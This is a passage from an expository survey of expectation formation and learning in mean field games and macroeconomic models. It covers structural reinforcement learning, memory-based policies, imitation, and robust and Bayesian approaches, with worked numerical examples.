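| Simple model, sticky prices and wages | 0.84 | 881 | 2,343 |
| The same, with a central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.55 | 12 | 24 |
| Larger model with sticky prices and wages | 0.89 | 33,100 | 89,800 |

The second row amounts to more than 200 years by the formula and more than 500 in simulation. The last amounts to more than 8,000 years by the formula. (The text of the paper says roughly 800, which doesn't match its own figure in quarters.)

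Sticky wages cause most of the delay. If unions expect high inflation, they raise wages now, because they may not be able to do so later. This raises firms' costs and prices, which confirms much of the expected inflation. A central bank that raises interest rates sharply in response breaks this link, so people see that they were wrong and learn faster.

These times depend on the shrinking weights. If people in the second row's economy used a constant weight of 0.05 per quarter, they would close two thirds of the gap in about 34 years. That is still slow, because they learn so little from each surprise. With a constant weight, their beliefs would also never settle completely in an economy with random shocks.

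Internalising learning doesn't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues compared it with anticipated utility in a simple model where the interest rate is stuck at zero, and learning was very slow in both cases.

Their models have no distribution of households, so the numbers don't carry over to mean field games, but $b$ should play the same role there. Learning would be fast in markets like Muth's, where high expected prices lead to low actual ones, and slow in markets like housing, where expecting high prices helps to raise them, especially when this effect is strong.

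Slow learning changes a model's predictions about policy. When the interest rate is stuck at zero, rational households in a simple New Keynesian model expect extra government spending to raise inflation. Higher expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, so they consume more, and output rises by much more than the extra spending. If households instead learn from past inflation, their expectations hardly change, and output rises by about as much as the extra spending.

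## Can agents learn good decisions without an explicit model of prices?

The learners in the last section estimated a rule for prices and then computed the best action given that rule. Agents can also adjust their actions directly, without estimating a rule, by doing more of whatever has worked well.

Muth's farmers could do this. Suppose the price is $P=12-Q$, where $Q$ is the average crop, and a farmer who plants $q$ earns $Pq-q^2/2$. After each harvest, the farmer asks whether a slightly larger crop would have earned more. An extra unit would have added $P-q$, so the farmer moves the next crop in that direction:

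$$q_{t+1}=q_t+g\,(P_t-q_t).$$

If all farmers start at 2 and $g=0.25$, they plant 4 the next year, then 5, then 5.5, and so on towards 6. At 6 the price is also 6, and nobody wants to change.

These farmers don't forecast prices, but they plant exactly the same crops as a farmer who expects the price to be $q_t$ and revises that forecast with a constant weight $g$. Actions learned from experience can therefore contain an implicit forecast.

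Farmers find out within a year whether a crop was too large. Someone saving for retirement may wait decades to see all the consequences of an action, so they need a way to judge it earlier.

### Learning values from experience

Reinforcement learning methods learn values or policies from experienced rewards when the transition probabilities are unknown. According to Rawat, the standard way to solve a Bellman equation needs those probabilities and updates every state at once, while reinforcement learning needs only sampled transitions and updates the state just visited.

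The basic method is temporal-difference learning. An agent keeps an estimate $v(x)$ of the value of each state $x$. After receiving the reward $r_t$ and moving to state $x_{t+1}$, it changes the estimate for the state it has left:

$$v(x_t)\leftarrow v(x_t)+g\,\big[r_t+\delta\,v(x_{t+1})-v(x_t)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. The bracket is the surprise, the difference between what the state turned out to be worth and what the agent had thought.

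Suppose a worker receives a reward of 1 in each month of work and 0 in each month without it, with $\delta=0.9$ and $g=0.1$. The worker currently values having a job at 8 and being unemployed at 6. If the worker keeps the job after a month of work, the value of a job moves a tenth of the way from 8 to $1+0.9\times8=8.2$, which raises it to 8.02. If the worker loses the job instead, the value moves a tenth of the way from 8 to $1+0.9\times6=6.4$, which lowers it to 7.84.

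The worker doesn't need to know that the risk of losing the job is 10% a month, because job losses lower the estimate in about one month out of ten. If the chance of finding a job is 40% a month and the weights shrink over time, the two estimates converge to 8.36 and 6.55, the values the Bellman equation gives with the true probabilities.

This update relies on the Markov property, because it uses the value of the next state in place of all later rewards. Suppose the price is 1 on Monday, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability on Tuesday, and 1 again on Wednesday, when the game ends. The reward is the square root of the price. On Tuesday, a price of 1.5 is worth 1.22 plus Wednesday's reward of 1, or 2.22. A learner who keeps one estimate per price can't tell Monday's 1 from Wednesday's, so it values a price of 1 at 2.97 and a price of 1.5 at 4.19, as if another Tuesday might follow Wednesday.

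Averaging total rewards over complete histories gives the correct value, 2.22, for a price of 1.5. A price of 1 still gets the same estimate on Monday and Wednesday, 1.98, which is halfway between its true values on those days, 2.97 and 1. So this method removes one of the two errors caused by ignoring the population, but removing the other requires more information.

### Structural reinforcement learning

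Yang and colleagues average over complete histories. They call their method structural because households already know part of the model, namely their own preferences, their budget and the probabilities of their own income changes. They don't know how prices move.

Their main example adds common shocks to an economy that Mark Huggett published in 1993. Households with uncertain incomes lend to and borrow from one another. The economy has no capital, so the interest rate must make total lending equal total borrowing. The common shock raises or lowers every household's income by the same percentage.

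A household's policy is a table that gives the amount to consume for each combination of wealth, income, common shock and interest rate. The distribution of households is not an input. With 200 levels of wealth, three of income, 30 of the common shock and 20 interest rates, the table has 360,000 entries.

The computer fills in the table as follows:

1. Start with a guess.
2. Simulate 512 economies for 170 years each. All households follow the table. The computer draws the common shocks, moves the full distribution and finds the interest rate each year.
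3. In each simulated economy, calculate the expected lifetime reward of a household in every starting state.
4. Average the results over the 512 economies and the starting states.
5. Calculate how this average would change if each entry of the table changed slightly, with the simulated prices held fixed. Adjust the table in the direction that raises the average.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the table no longer changes.

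Steps 3 and 4 use the formula

$$\widehat v=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\delta^t\,\mathbf A^n_{0\to t}\,u\big(c(z^n_t,p^n_t)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated economies and $u(c)$ is the reward from consumption. The matrix $\mathbf A^n_{0\to t}$ contains the probabilities that a household starting in each state will be in each other state after $t$ years of economy $n$. This matrix is where the household's knowledge of its own situation enters. The worker above had to wait for an actual job loss to learn from it, and the estimate jumped by $+0.02$ or $-0.16$. A worker who knew the 10% risk could use the average of the two, $+0.002$, every month. Only the prices and the common shocks remain to be sampled, so the results are much less noisy.

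Finding the interest rate in step 2 is usually the slowest part of solving such a model. Here the table already lists what each household would save at every interest rate, so the computer only has to add up these amounts over the population and pick the rate at which the total is zero. Yang and colleagues report that a project comparing solution methods, published in 2010, originally included the Huggett economy with common shocks but dropped it after no team solved it.

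The result is a competitive equilibrium because step 5 holds prices fixed. In the farmers' market above, a farmer who takes the price as given wants $q=P$, so everybody plants 6 and earns 18. If the computer instead allowed for the table's effect on the price, it would maximise $(12-q)q-q^2/2$, choose a crop of 4 and raise everybody's profit to 24. A cartel would make the same choice, but no farmer would stick to it, because one farmer who planted 8 at the cartel's price of 8 would earn 32.

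The outcome is an unusual kind of restricted perceptions equilibrium. Unlike Krusell and Smith's households, which choose the best plan given a simple model of how capital moves, these households have no model and follow the best policy among those that depend only on their own state, the common shock and today's price. If the same price can occur with different populations, this policy is a compromise between what would be best for each. The best compromise can depend on how often each population comes up in the simulations, and therefore on how the economist starts them. A household with rational expectations doesn't have this problem, since one policy is best for it from every starting point.

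### How fast and how accurate is it?

Yang and colleagues also solved the Krusell-Smith economy and a New Keynesian economy with differing households. Moll (2026), in *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, reported newer run times, each averaged over ten runs on a single graphics processor.

| Economy | How prices form | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell-Smith | Formula for the interest rate and wage | 57 seconds | 37 seconds |
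| Huggett with common shocks | Lending must equal borrowing | 75 seconds | 46 seconds |
| New Keynesian | Several markets, and firms that set their own prices | 200 seconds | 246 seconds |

The New Keynesian economy is harder because firms pay a cost to change their prices. They therefore want to know future inflation, which depends on what other firms expect. The usual methods solve for these expectations in a separate loop. Yang and colleagues instead also give firms a table of inflation as a function of the wage and productivity, and improve it using the same simulated histories they use for the households' table.

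The evidence on accuracy is strongest for the Krusell-Smith economy. Yang and colleagues compared their solution with the one from *DeepHAM*, which keeps the whole distribution in the value function. They started both solutions from the same distribution and gave them the same productivity shocks. On their graphs, the paths of total consumption and capital are nearly indistinguishable. But this economy is an easy test, because its two prices together provide all the information that Krusell and Smith's households use for their very accurate forecasts.

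In the Huggett economy, Yang and colleagues compared their method with a conventional one only for a simplified version, in which the interest rate follows a given Markov process. The two policies were almost the same. This confirms that the method solves a household's problem correctly when today's price is all the household needs to forecast future prices, but it doesn't test the case in which the household needs more information.

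They also tested that case by letting households in the full Huggett economy remember last year's interest rate as well. Consumption hardly changed, which suggests that one more year of prices helps households there very little. The test doesn't show what a longer memory would add.

For the New Keynesian economy, the main evidence is that independent runs give similar policies and that markets nearly clear, with households' total demand for bonds within 0.22% of supply on average. Neither result shows how close the solution is to rational expectations.

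The policies are least reliable in states that the simulations rarely reach. Ten independent runs that each used 512 simulated economies agreed closely except at high wealth, but with only 24 economies, rich households behaved quite differently from run to run. The policies should also be less reliable when the whole economy is in a rare condition, such as a crisis. Yang and colleagues consider financial crises a promising application, but their experiments don't include any.

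### Adding a memory of past prices

Because prices lack the Markov property, past prices can help predict future ones. In the three-day example, an agent who remembers Tuesday's price knows on Wednesday that the price won't move again. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) extends the structural method to agents with this kind of memory.

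Memory usually makes these problems much larger. If agents remember their own past, two agents with the same wealth but different histories may act differently, so the computer has to track the share of agents with each possible history. With 100 individual states, there are a million possible histories after three periods and $10^{60}$ after 30.

Wibault and colleagues let agents remember only what everybody can see, such as prices. All agents then have the same memory, so the population is still a distribution over 100 states. A recurrent neural network compresses the public history into a list of 64 numbers, which it updates once per period from the previous list and the newest observation. The policy depends on the agent's own state and this list.

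The restriction can lower agents' rewards only if an agent's private past contains extra information about the economy. Wibault and colleagues give an example where it does. Half the agents are in state 0 and half in state 1. A common shock, which nobody sees, either leaves everybody in place or makes everybody switch. The population looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the shock, but an agent who remembers its own previous state can tell which one occurred. If agents earn 1 for naming the shock correctly, those with a private memory earn 1 and the others earn ½ on average. Similarly, a worker whose employer has just cut everybody's hours might learn something about the state of the economy before any published figure shows it.

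Wibault and colleagues measured a policy's quality by its exploitability, the amount one agent could gain by switching to the best possible policy while everyone else keeps the learned one. Exploitability is zero in a Nash equilibrium. They let the deviating agent see the whole population and the common shock, which the other agents can't see, so the measure overstates the distance from an equilibrium among agents with limited information.

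They compared five methods:

- **The structural method with memory**, which is their own.
- **The structural method without memory**, from Yang and colleagues.
- **Independent policy learning**, in which the computer samples thousands of individual agents and improves their policy from the rewards they receive, with no knowledge of the transition probabilities.
- **The same with memory.**
- **Online mirror descent**, a method designed for mean field games, which estimates the value of each action and shifts gradually towards the better ones.

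| Game | What everybody sees | What memory reveals | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents want to stay close to the average position, while a common shock pushes all of them one way and later the other way | The average position | Which way the shock will push, and when | Methods without memory do badly |
| Agents want to be near a beach bar, but not right next to it when it closes, which may happen halfway through | The average position, the bar's location and whether it is open | How soon the bar may close | Methods without memory do badly |
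| A Krusell-Smith economy that lasts 128 periods | The interest rate and the wage | How soon the economy will end | The structural method does about equally well with and without memory |

The structural method with memory was the only method to have the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in all three games. Both structural methods converged about ten times as fast as the others. They don't seem to have benefited from better tuning, since Wibault and colleagues tried three settings for each structural method, 81 for each version of independent policy learning and 243 for online mirror descent.

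In the beach game, agents with memory leave just before the bar might close. In the Krusell-Smith economy, they spend their savings as the last period approaches, which raises the interest rate and lowers the wage. Wibault and colleagues call this a more behaviourally realistic equilibrium, although real households don't expect the economy to end in a known year. The behaviour is a sign that the memory works, but the agents have mostly learned to track the time. They don't see the date in any of the three games, and knowing it would give them much of what they get from the history of prices.

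This may explain an apparent disagreement between the two papers. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues cite the same experiments for the claim that a full price history doesn't materially change policies in the Krusell-Smith model. The claim is consistent with the similar exploitability of the two methods, but not with the rush to spend in the last periods. Before those periods it is plausible, because the two current prices already reveal total capital. History should matter more in an economy where prices reveal less, such as one with houses or rare crises, but neither paper tests such an economy.

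Wibault and colleagues don't prove that their method converges. Existing proofs require strong conditions that their games don't satisfy, such as agents who see everything and rewards that change smoothly with the population.

### A way to compute or a theory of behaviour?

Moll writes that the learning from simulations in both papers is done "by the computational economist, not the model agents", so it is not a claim about how people learn. Yang and colleagues say their method meets two of Moll's three criteria for replacing rational expectations, tractability and a response to policy changes, but not the third, consistency with evidence on how people form expectations.

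One can usually tell the two uses apart by whether time passes in the model during learning. Jacobson's home buyers revise their forecasts every two years, and house prices react, so their mistakes are part of what the model describes. In structural reinforcement learning, the computer simulates 170 years, changes the table slightly, and starts again from year 0. When the economist later uses the model to study a recession, households have the finished table and no longer adjust it, so the bad decisions from earlier tables are not part of the modeled history.

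By this test, most of the literature on learning in mean field games is about computing equilibria. In fictitious play, one of its oldest methods, agents respond to the average of the populations in all earlier rounds. In the earlier example where agents wanted to end up at $-3$ times the final mean, repeatedly responding to the latest outcome moved them further and further from the equilibrium at 0.2. With fictitious play, agents who first expect a mean of 1 go on to expect 0, 0.167, 0.188 and 0.194. Each round replays the whole game from the beginning.

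Commuters, for example, replay the same game every morning when they choose a route, so fictitious play could reasonably describe how they learn which roads will be busy. Households, however, live through a single economic history, so for them the rounds of fictitious play can only be steps in a calculation.

Q-learning applies the temporal-difference update to state-action pairs, so an agent learns the value of each action without knowing the transition probabilities. In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) trace reinforcement learning in mean field games to three groups that published in 2019 and 2020, all of which aimed to compute Nash equilibria using a simulator. *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a 2022 survey by Mathieu Laurière and others, covers the case in which the population follows a single path.

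More recent work has kept this aim. Xu, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regularized Competitive Equilibria of Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models via Reinforcement Learning*, look for the equilibrium of a labour market with very many households and firms. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* uses reinforcement learning to find best responses inside fictitious play and a second network to represent the average of past policies. Other groups have extended fictitious play and online mirror descent to handle common shocks.

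Independent learning comes closer to a theory of behaviour, because each player in a finite population learns only from its own experience. Wibault and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bora Yongacoglu and others that such learning can converge when players see the same public signal and have no memory. The proof doesn't cover common shocks, which are the reason to look for a replacement for rational expectations.

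### Copying people who already know what to do

Agents could also avoid forecasting by imitating others. Lambrecht and Laurière study a learner who watches a population of experts playing a Nash equilibrium but doesn't know the experts' rewards. With common shocks, the learner has to copy how the experts respond to the population as well as to their individual states. For example, a household that saw others save 10% of their income in a boom would be wrong to keep saving 10% in a slump, when others may save a different share. In three simulated games, imitators who ignored the population failed to reproduce the equilibrium.

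Their theorems separate two questions, how well one imitator does among experts and what happens when everybody imitates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average difference, at any date, between the action probabilities of imitators and experts, let $H$ be the number of periods, and let rewards lie between $-r$ and $r$. A single imitator's total reward then differs from an expert's by at most

$$H^2\,\varepsilon\, r.$$

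With 30 periods, $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is 0.9, compared with a largest possible total of 30.

If everybody imitates, small errors change the population, and the imitators end up in situations where they have never seen an expert. The bound on exploitability now grows exponentially with the number of periods. With moderate assumptions about how strongly agents and the population affect each other, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of about 26, which is nearly useless. These are worst cases, and the actual losses may be far smaller. The bound also improves greatly if imitators match the experts' whole distribution of states and actions instead of matching their decisions one at a time.

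Imitation is attractive as a theory of behaviour because it does not require anyone to understand prices, and people do copy their neighbours' mortgages and pension plans. But the experts being imitated must have learned the equilibrium somehow, and in Lambrecht and Laurière's experiments they learn it through fictitious play.

### Could a real household learn this way?

In the Huggett economy, a household that follows the finished table needs to know only its wealth, its income, the state of the economy and the interest rate. But producing the table takes about 480 rounds of learning, each using 512 histories of 170 years, or roughly 40 million simulated years in total.

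Productivity in these experiments changes slowly, with 90% of any deviation from normal carrying over to the next year. A person with 50 years of experience could therefore estimate average productivity about as precisely as three independent observations would allow. The data from one round of simulation are equivalent to nearly 5,000 independent observations.

The number of years is one obstacle. Another is that, to simulate the economy, the computer needs the same facts about it that agents must know under rational expectations. Households in the model don't see the transition probabilities, but their policy reflects an almost unlimited number of unbiased draws from them, which is nearly as good as knowing them. The method avoids the calculation that rational expectations requires but still needs most of the knowledge, which the economist must have to write the simulator.

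The close match with *DeepHAM* supports part of the "as if" defence, since it shows that a household in the Krusell-Smith economy can behave almost exactly like a rational one if it has the right rule.

The close match with rational expectations is not evidence that real households would find the rule. The simulated households got it from 512 alternative histories per round, and a method that samples correctly without limit should come close to rational expectations whenever current prices contain enough information. A poor match would have meant either that prices left out something important or that the method had failed. The comparison therefore tests the restriction on what households see and the quality of the solver, not a theory of learning.

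A close match would even count against a behavioural theory if people's expectations in fact differ from rational ones. The theory would have to reproduce those differences, and a model whose households act as if they were rational would not produce them.

Yang and colleagues suggest three changes that could turn their method into a theory of how people form expectations. Households would update their policies continuously as they live through a single history. They would give more weight to some experiences than to others, just as people seem to give more weight to events they have lived through themselves. And they might learn a model of prices instead of relying only on the rewards they have received.

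The last change matters most when there is news. Suppose the government announces a tax on capital that will start in two years. Households that learn only from rewards and base their decisions only on current prices won't respond until prices or their own incomes change. Households with even a crude model of prices can respond on the day of the announcement.

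## What if agents know that they are uncertain about the probabilities?

The agents in earlier sections act on one forecast at a time. Some are sure of a wrong forecast, and least-squares learners treat their latest estimate as certain until they replace it. But people often know that they are uncertain about the probabilities. An unemployed worker might think the chance of finding a job this month is between 20% and 60%, without being able to say more.

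The worker could plan for the worst case, a chance of 20%. Or the worker could assign probabilities to the possible models, average over them, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A worker who gives equal weight to 20% and 60% expects a 40% chance in the first month. The expected chance falls to 33% after one month without success and to 28% after two, because failure is more likely if jobs are scarce.

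In a very large population, this kind of uncertainty can disappear quickly. Suppose employment is 80% today and employed workers lose their jobs with a probability of 10% a month. Next month employment will be 76% if the chance of finding a job is 20%, and 84% if it is 60%, so anyone who sees next month's employment can work out the chance of finding a job. Uncertainty about a probability that affects everybody lasts only if agents don't see the population, if common shocks add noise to what they see, or if the probability can keep changing.

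### Planning for the worst case

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, replace the true transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal P(m)$ of possible ones, which may depend on the population distribution $m$. If an agent follows the policy $\pi'$ and everybody else follows $\pi$, the agent's value is

$$V^{\pi',\pi}(x,m)=\inf_{P_0,P_1,\dots}\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t R(x_t,\alpha_t,m_t)\right],\qquad P_t\in\mathcal P(m_t),$$

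where $\delta$ is the discount factor. (Their reward may also depend on the agent's next state.) The infimum is the worst result that any sequence of possible probabilities can produce. These probabilities move the agent and the population together, and they can change every period, so past data never narrow the set. A policy $\pi$ is an equilibrium if no $\pi'$ gives a higher value in any state and any population.

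The same value satisfies a Bellman equation, which looks for the worst case one period at a time:

$$V^{\pi',\pi}(x,m)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P(m)}\mathbb E_P\big[R(x,\alpha,m)+\delta V^{\pi',\pi}(x',m')\big].$$

The value function depends on the distribution $m$ here even though the model has no common shocks. Agents don't know the transition probabilities, so they can't compute the population's path in advance. They have to observe $m$ and decide what to do for every $m$ that might arise, as they would with common shocks.

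Langner, Neufeld and Park (2024), in *Markov-Nash equilibria in mean-field games under model uncertainty*, avoid this by fixing the population's path first. Given a path $m_0,\dots,m_{T-1}$, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P_0,\dots,P_{T-1}}\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(x_t,\alpha_t,m_t)\right].$$

The worst case now affects only the agent's own movements. An equilibrium consists of a policy, worst-case probabilities and the path they produce together. The policy depends only on the date and the agent's own state.

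In continuous time, this approach puts a minimum over generators inside the HJB equation, and the worst-case generator also moves the population in the Fokker-Planck equation. Both equations therefore use the same generator, as they do under rational expectations, and agents forecast the population correctly if the worst case actually occurs. If workers plan on a 20% chance of finding a job, the equilibrium path leads to 67% employment. If the true chance is 40%, actual employment will settle at 80%, and the policy does not specify how workers should respond to the difference.

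### An example in which the two approaches disagree

Liang and colleagues argue that fixing the path commits agents to a plan they would want to revise and misrepresents their individual incentives. They support this with a one-period example. Agents start in state 1 or state 2, with 30% in state 2, and nobody leaves state 2. Each agent chooses an effort $u$ between 0 and 1 and immediately receives $0.3u-u^2/2$. An agent in state 1 then moves to state 2 with a probability that may differ from $u$ by up to 0.2. If it stays in state 1, it receives a final reward of $S^2/2$, discounted by 0.9, where $S$ is the share of agents who end up in state 2.

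For a fixed $S$, the worst case for an agent in state 1 is that it moves with probability $u+0.2$ and loses the final reward. The agent's optimal effort is then $u=0.3-0.45S^2$. The share must also satisfy $S=0.3+0.7(u+0.2)$, and solving the two equations together gives $u=0.162$ and $S=0.554$.

If the same unknown probabilities govern every agent's moves, the worst case is quite different. When nobody moves, the agent keeps its claim to the final reward, but $S$ stays at 0.3 and the reward is tiny. Liang and colleagues calculate what an agent in state 1 would gain by choosing more effort than the others. They assume the unknown probabilities for two effort levels differ by no more than the effort levels do.

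| | Agent chooses 0.162, like everybody else | Agent chooses 0.26, others choose 0.162 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.0355 | 0.0442 |
| Probability of moving, in the worst case | 0 | 0.098 |
| Discounted final reward, in the worst case | 0.0405 | 0.0365 |
| Total | 0.0760 | 0.0807 |

The agent gains about 6% by deviating, so the equilibrium with a fixed path is not an equilibrium under their objective.

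The fixed-path equilibrium is still consistent, because 0.162 is the best effort when the agent takes $S=0.554$ as given. But agents in that equilibrium expect at least 0.123 in total, and they would get only 0.076 if nobody moved. Fixing the path therefore understates the danger when one set of unknown probabilities applies to everybody. It is more reasonable when agents doubt only their own prospects and have good reason to trust a forecast of the population. For example, a worker may believe the official employment forecast but not be sure that it applies to people with the same skills.

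### Large finite populations

Both papers connect their equilibrium to games with $N$ players. Liang and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium policy of the infinite game varies continuously with the distribution, it is nearly an equilibrium of the $N$-player game when $N$ is large, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Conversely, if equilibrium policies of the finite games converge uniformly as $N$ grows to a policy that is also continuous in the distribution, the limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game.

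They also prove that every finite-horizon game has an equilibrium. Whether every infinite-horizon game has one remains open, because an agent's best policy may change abruptly when the population changes slightly. They solve one infinite-horizon example completely. Agents in it earn $m_2u-u^2/2$ per period, where $m_2$ is the share of agents in state 2, and their own state doesn't affect their reward. Everybody chooses $u=m_2$, however uncertain the probabilities are. With the same margin of 0.2 and half the population in state 2, next period's share could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. Agents cautiously value their future as if it will be 0.65, but they still choose $u=0.5$.

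Langner and colleagues prove that their equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of probabilities vary smoothly enough. Their result for finite populations also assumes that the worst case for a player in the $N$-player game approaches the worst case in the infinite game. The one-period example appears to violate this assumption. In a large finite population, the worst case is that nobody moves, but when the path is fixed, the worst case is that agents move with a probability of 36%. Langner and colleagues verify the assumption for a model of lenders who repeatedly renew their loan portfolios.

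### Averaging over possible models

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior $q_0$, which gives a probability to each possible value of an unknown parameter $\theta$, and solves

$$\max_\pi\ \int\mathbb E_\theta\left[\sum_{t}\delta^tR(x_t,\alpha_t,m_t)\right]q_0(d\theta).$$

After each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by the likelihood of what it saw under that $\theta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. It plans with its future learning in mind, so its value function takes its current probabilities $q_t$ as an argument.

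In a mean field game, the other agents' behaviour depends on their beliefs, so an agent also needs to know what they are learning.

*Mean field games with incomplete information* (Bertucci, 2022) studies agents who know the transition probabilities but not the initial distribution of the population. They share a prior over possible distributions. In the simplest version, they see only their own state during the game and learn nothing about the others. Each candidate distribution then evolves under the same policy and keeps its original probability.

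For example, in the game from the section on wrong forecasts, agents want to finish at half the final population mean, and moving is costly. Suppose they know only that the initial mean is 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The expected final mean is 2/3, so they aim for 1/3, as they would if they knew that the initial mean was 1. If the initial mean is 1.5, the final mean is 0.917, but it would have been 1 if agents had known the initial mean.

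Bertucci treats an agent's own position as uninformative about the population. But an agent who regarded its position as a random draw from the unknown distribution would learn something about that distribution.

Bertucci proves that an equilibrium exists, but uniqueness needs a stronger condition than the usual one, that agents dislike crowding. Suppose the cost of crowding is the square root of the average position. If the average is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, the expected cost is about 0.45. If the average is certain to be 0.3, the cost is about 0.55. The expected average is higher in the first case, at 0.4, but the expected cost is lower. So agents who dislike crowding whenever they know the population may not dislike it on average when they are uncertain about the population.

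Bertucci also considers agents who see the payments that the population generates. If every distribution leads to different payments, agents identify the true distribution immediately. If payments depend on only a few statistics, as prices do, learning takes time. For example, populations A and B from the section on common shocks have the same price today. An agent who gives them equal probability expects a reward of 0.983 tomorrow. Tomorrow's price will be 0.5 or 1.5 if today's population is A and 1 if it is B, so the agent will then know which it was.

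In this version, the value function in the master equation depends on a probability distribution over distributions, which is an even larger object than the distribution itself. Bertucci derives the equation only formally and has partial results on uniqueness.

**An unknown fact.** Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction*, model agents who want to know whether something is true, such as whether a new product is good. Each agent watches a noisy signal of its own, pays for the time it spends watching, and eventually stops and decides. If $q$ is its current probability that the answer is yes, it chooses the stopping time $\tau$ that minimises

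$$\mathbb E\left[\int_0^\tau f(s,q_s)\,ds+\min\{a_0q_\tau,\ a_1(1-q_\tau)\}\right].$$

Here $f$ is the cost of watching, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the penalties for wrongly deciding no and wrongly deciding yes. At every date there are two boundaries. An agent keeps watching while $q$ lies between them and decides when $q$ reaches one of them.

The agents interact through the quality of their signals. An agent's belief $q$ moves according to $dq=b\,q(1-q)\,dZ$, where $Z$ is a Brownian motion and $b$ measures how informative the signal is. The value of $b$ depends on how many agents have already stopped, when they stopped, and what they decided. For example, buyers who leave detailed reviews help those who are still undecided. Heavy selling in a financial market can have the opposite effect, because it makes prices noisier.

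Agents begin with different priors, but they know the distribution of these priors and how the others' decisions affect the signals, so they can work out when the others will stop. In equilibrium, the pattern of stopping times and decisions they expect is the one that occurs. Souganidis and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists. In the game with $N$ players, the most anyone could gain by deviating shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N-1}$.

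The agents' policy stays simple because it depends only on the date and $q$. This is partly because the equilibrium pattern averages over both possible answers, so it is the same whichever is true. If everybody were learning about the same product, more people would decide yes when it was good, and an agent who saw all their decisions could work out the answer.

In partially observed mean field games, agents know the model but don't see their own state exactly. For example, a bank might have only a noisy measure of its reserves. In most of this literature, agents can use everything they have observed so far, but in *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, 2026), they can use only the current signal.

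Suppose a bank's reserves deviate from their normal level with a variance of 1, and the measurement error also has a variance of 1. After a reading of 4, the bank's best estimate of the deviation is 2. If its reserves stay the same and a second, independent reading is 0, the bank's estimate is 1.33 if it remembers both readings, but 0 if it uses only the latest one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Agents do not observe the population, which is random, and their policy depends only on the date and the current signal. To find the best policy, however, an agent must know the joint probability distribution of the states, the shocks and the population. So these agents know less about their own situation than agents in the standard model, but they know just as much about how the economy works.

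### When the analyst learns instead

In Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, the agents have nothing to learn. They know the true parameter and play the Nash equilibrium for it. An outside observer sees a few paths of the population, blurred by common shocks, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the parameters of the rewards and the transition probabilities. (They contrast this with a 2025 paper by Shmaya and Ziliotto, in which the players themselves do Bayesian learning during the game.)

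The observer needs to know how likely the observed paths are under each possible parameter, which would normally require solving a new game for each one. Lambrecht and Laurière constructed one larger game whose equilibrium contains the policies for all parameters. They recovered the true parameters accurately in three simulated games and also applied the method to public data from an electricity market. Some parameters cannot be told apart with any amount of data because they give the observed paths the same probabilities.

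The estimates depend on assuming that the agents have rational expectations. In the selling game from the opening section with $\kappa=\phi=1$, for example, an analyst might see investors sell their average inventory at a rate of 1.28. If the investors have rational expectations, the effect of selling on the price is $\theta=1$. If they expect the current selling speed to last, the same rate implies $\theta=0.44$. An analyst who is wrong about the investors' expectations will therefore misestimate $\theta$ by a factor of more than two, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

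### Caution, noisy choices and short plans

A risk-averse agent can use a criterion between the Bayesian average and the worst case. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) studies agents who know the transition probabilities but are unsure which of finitely many initial distributions is correct. Its motivating example is a disease that a health report may have missed.

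Suppose a policy is worth 0 if nobody is infected, which has a probability of 99%, and −100 if the disease is already spreading. The average is −1, which hardly reflects the danger, and the worst case is −100. An exponential measure of risk,

$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda V}\big],$$

gives −54 for $\lambda=0.1$. It approaches the average as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $\lambda$ grows. The agents' policies don't depend on the actual population, so they need to follow one path for each possible starting point and no others.

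Jeloka and colleagues combine this caution with noisy decisions, a separate departure from the standard model. Eich and colleagues call the noisy version a quantal response equilibrium. Agents estimate each action's value with random errors, so they usually but not always choose the best one. In a common version, the probability of choosing an action with value $Q$ is proportional to $e^{Q/\eta}$. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, agents choose the better one 73% of the time when $\eta=1$ and 99% of the time when $\eta=0.2$.

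These agents make mistakes about what to do, but they calculate values from the true probabilities. Agents in the receding-horizon games of Eich and colleagues also use the true probabilities and only plan less far ahead. Either change could occur together with wrong beliefs, and someone who saw only the agents' actions might find it hard to tell a noisy choice from a mistaken forecast.

### What agents must still know

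| Model | Who is uncertain, and about what | What agents must know | What their policy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langner and colleagues | Agents, about the transition probabilities | The set of possible probabilities and the population's path | Date, own state |
| Liang and colleagues | Agents, about the transition probabilities | The set, and what others would do in every population | Own state, population |
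| Bertucci, others unseen | Agents, about the initial population | The common prior and the others' policy | Date, own state |
| Bertucci, payments seen | Agents, about the population | The same, and how everybody updates | Date, own state, beliefs about the population |
| Souganidis and colleagues | Agents, about a yes-or-no fact | The distribution of priors, and how others learn and affect the signals | Date, own belief |
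| Zhang and colleagues | Agents, about their own state and the population | The joint distribution of states, shocks and population | Date, current signal |
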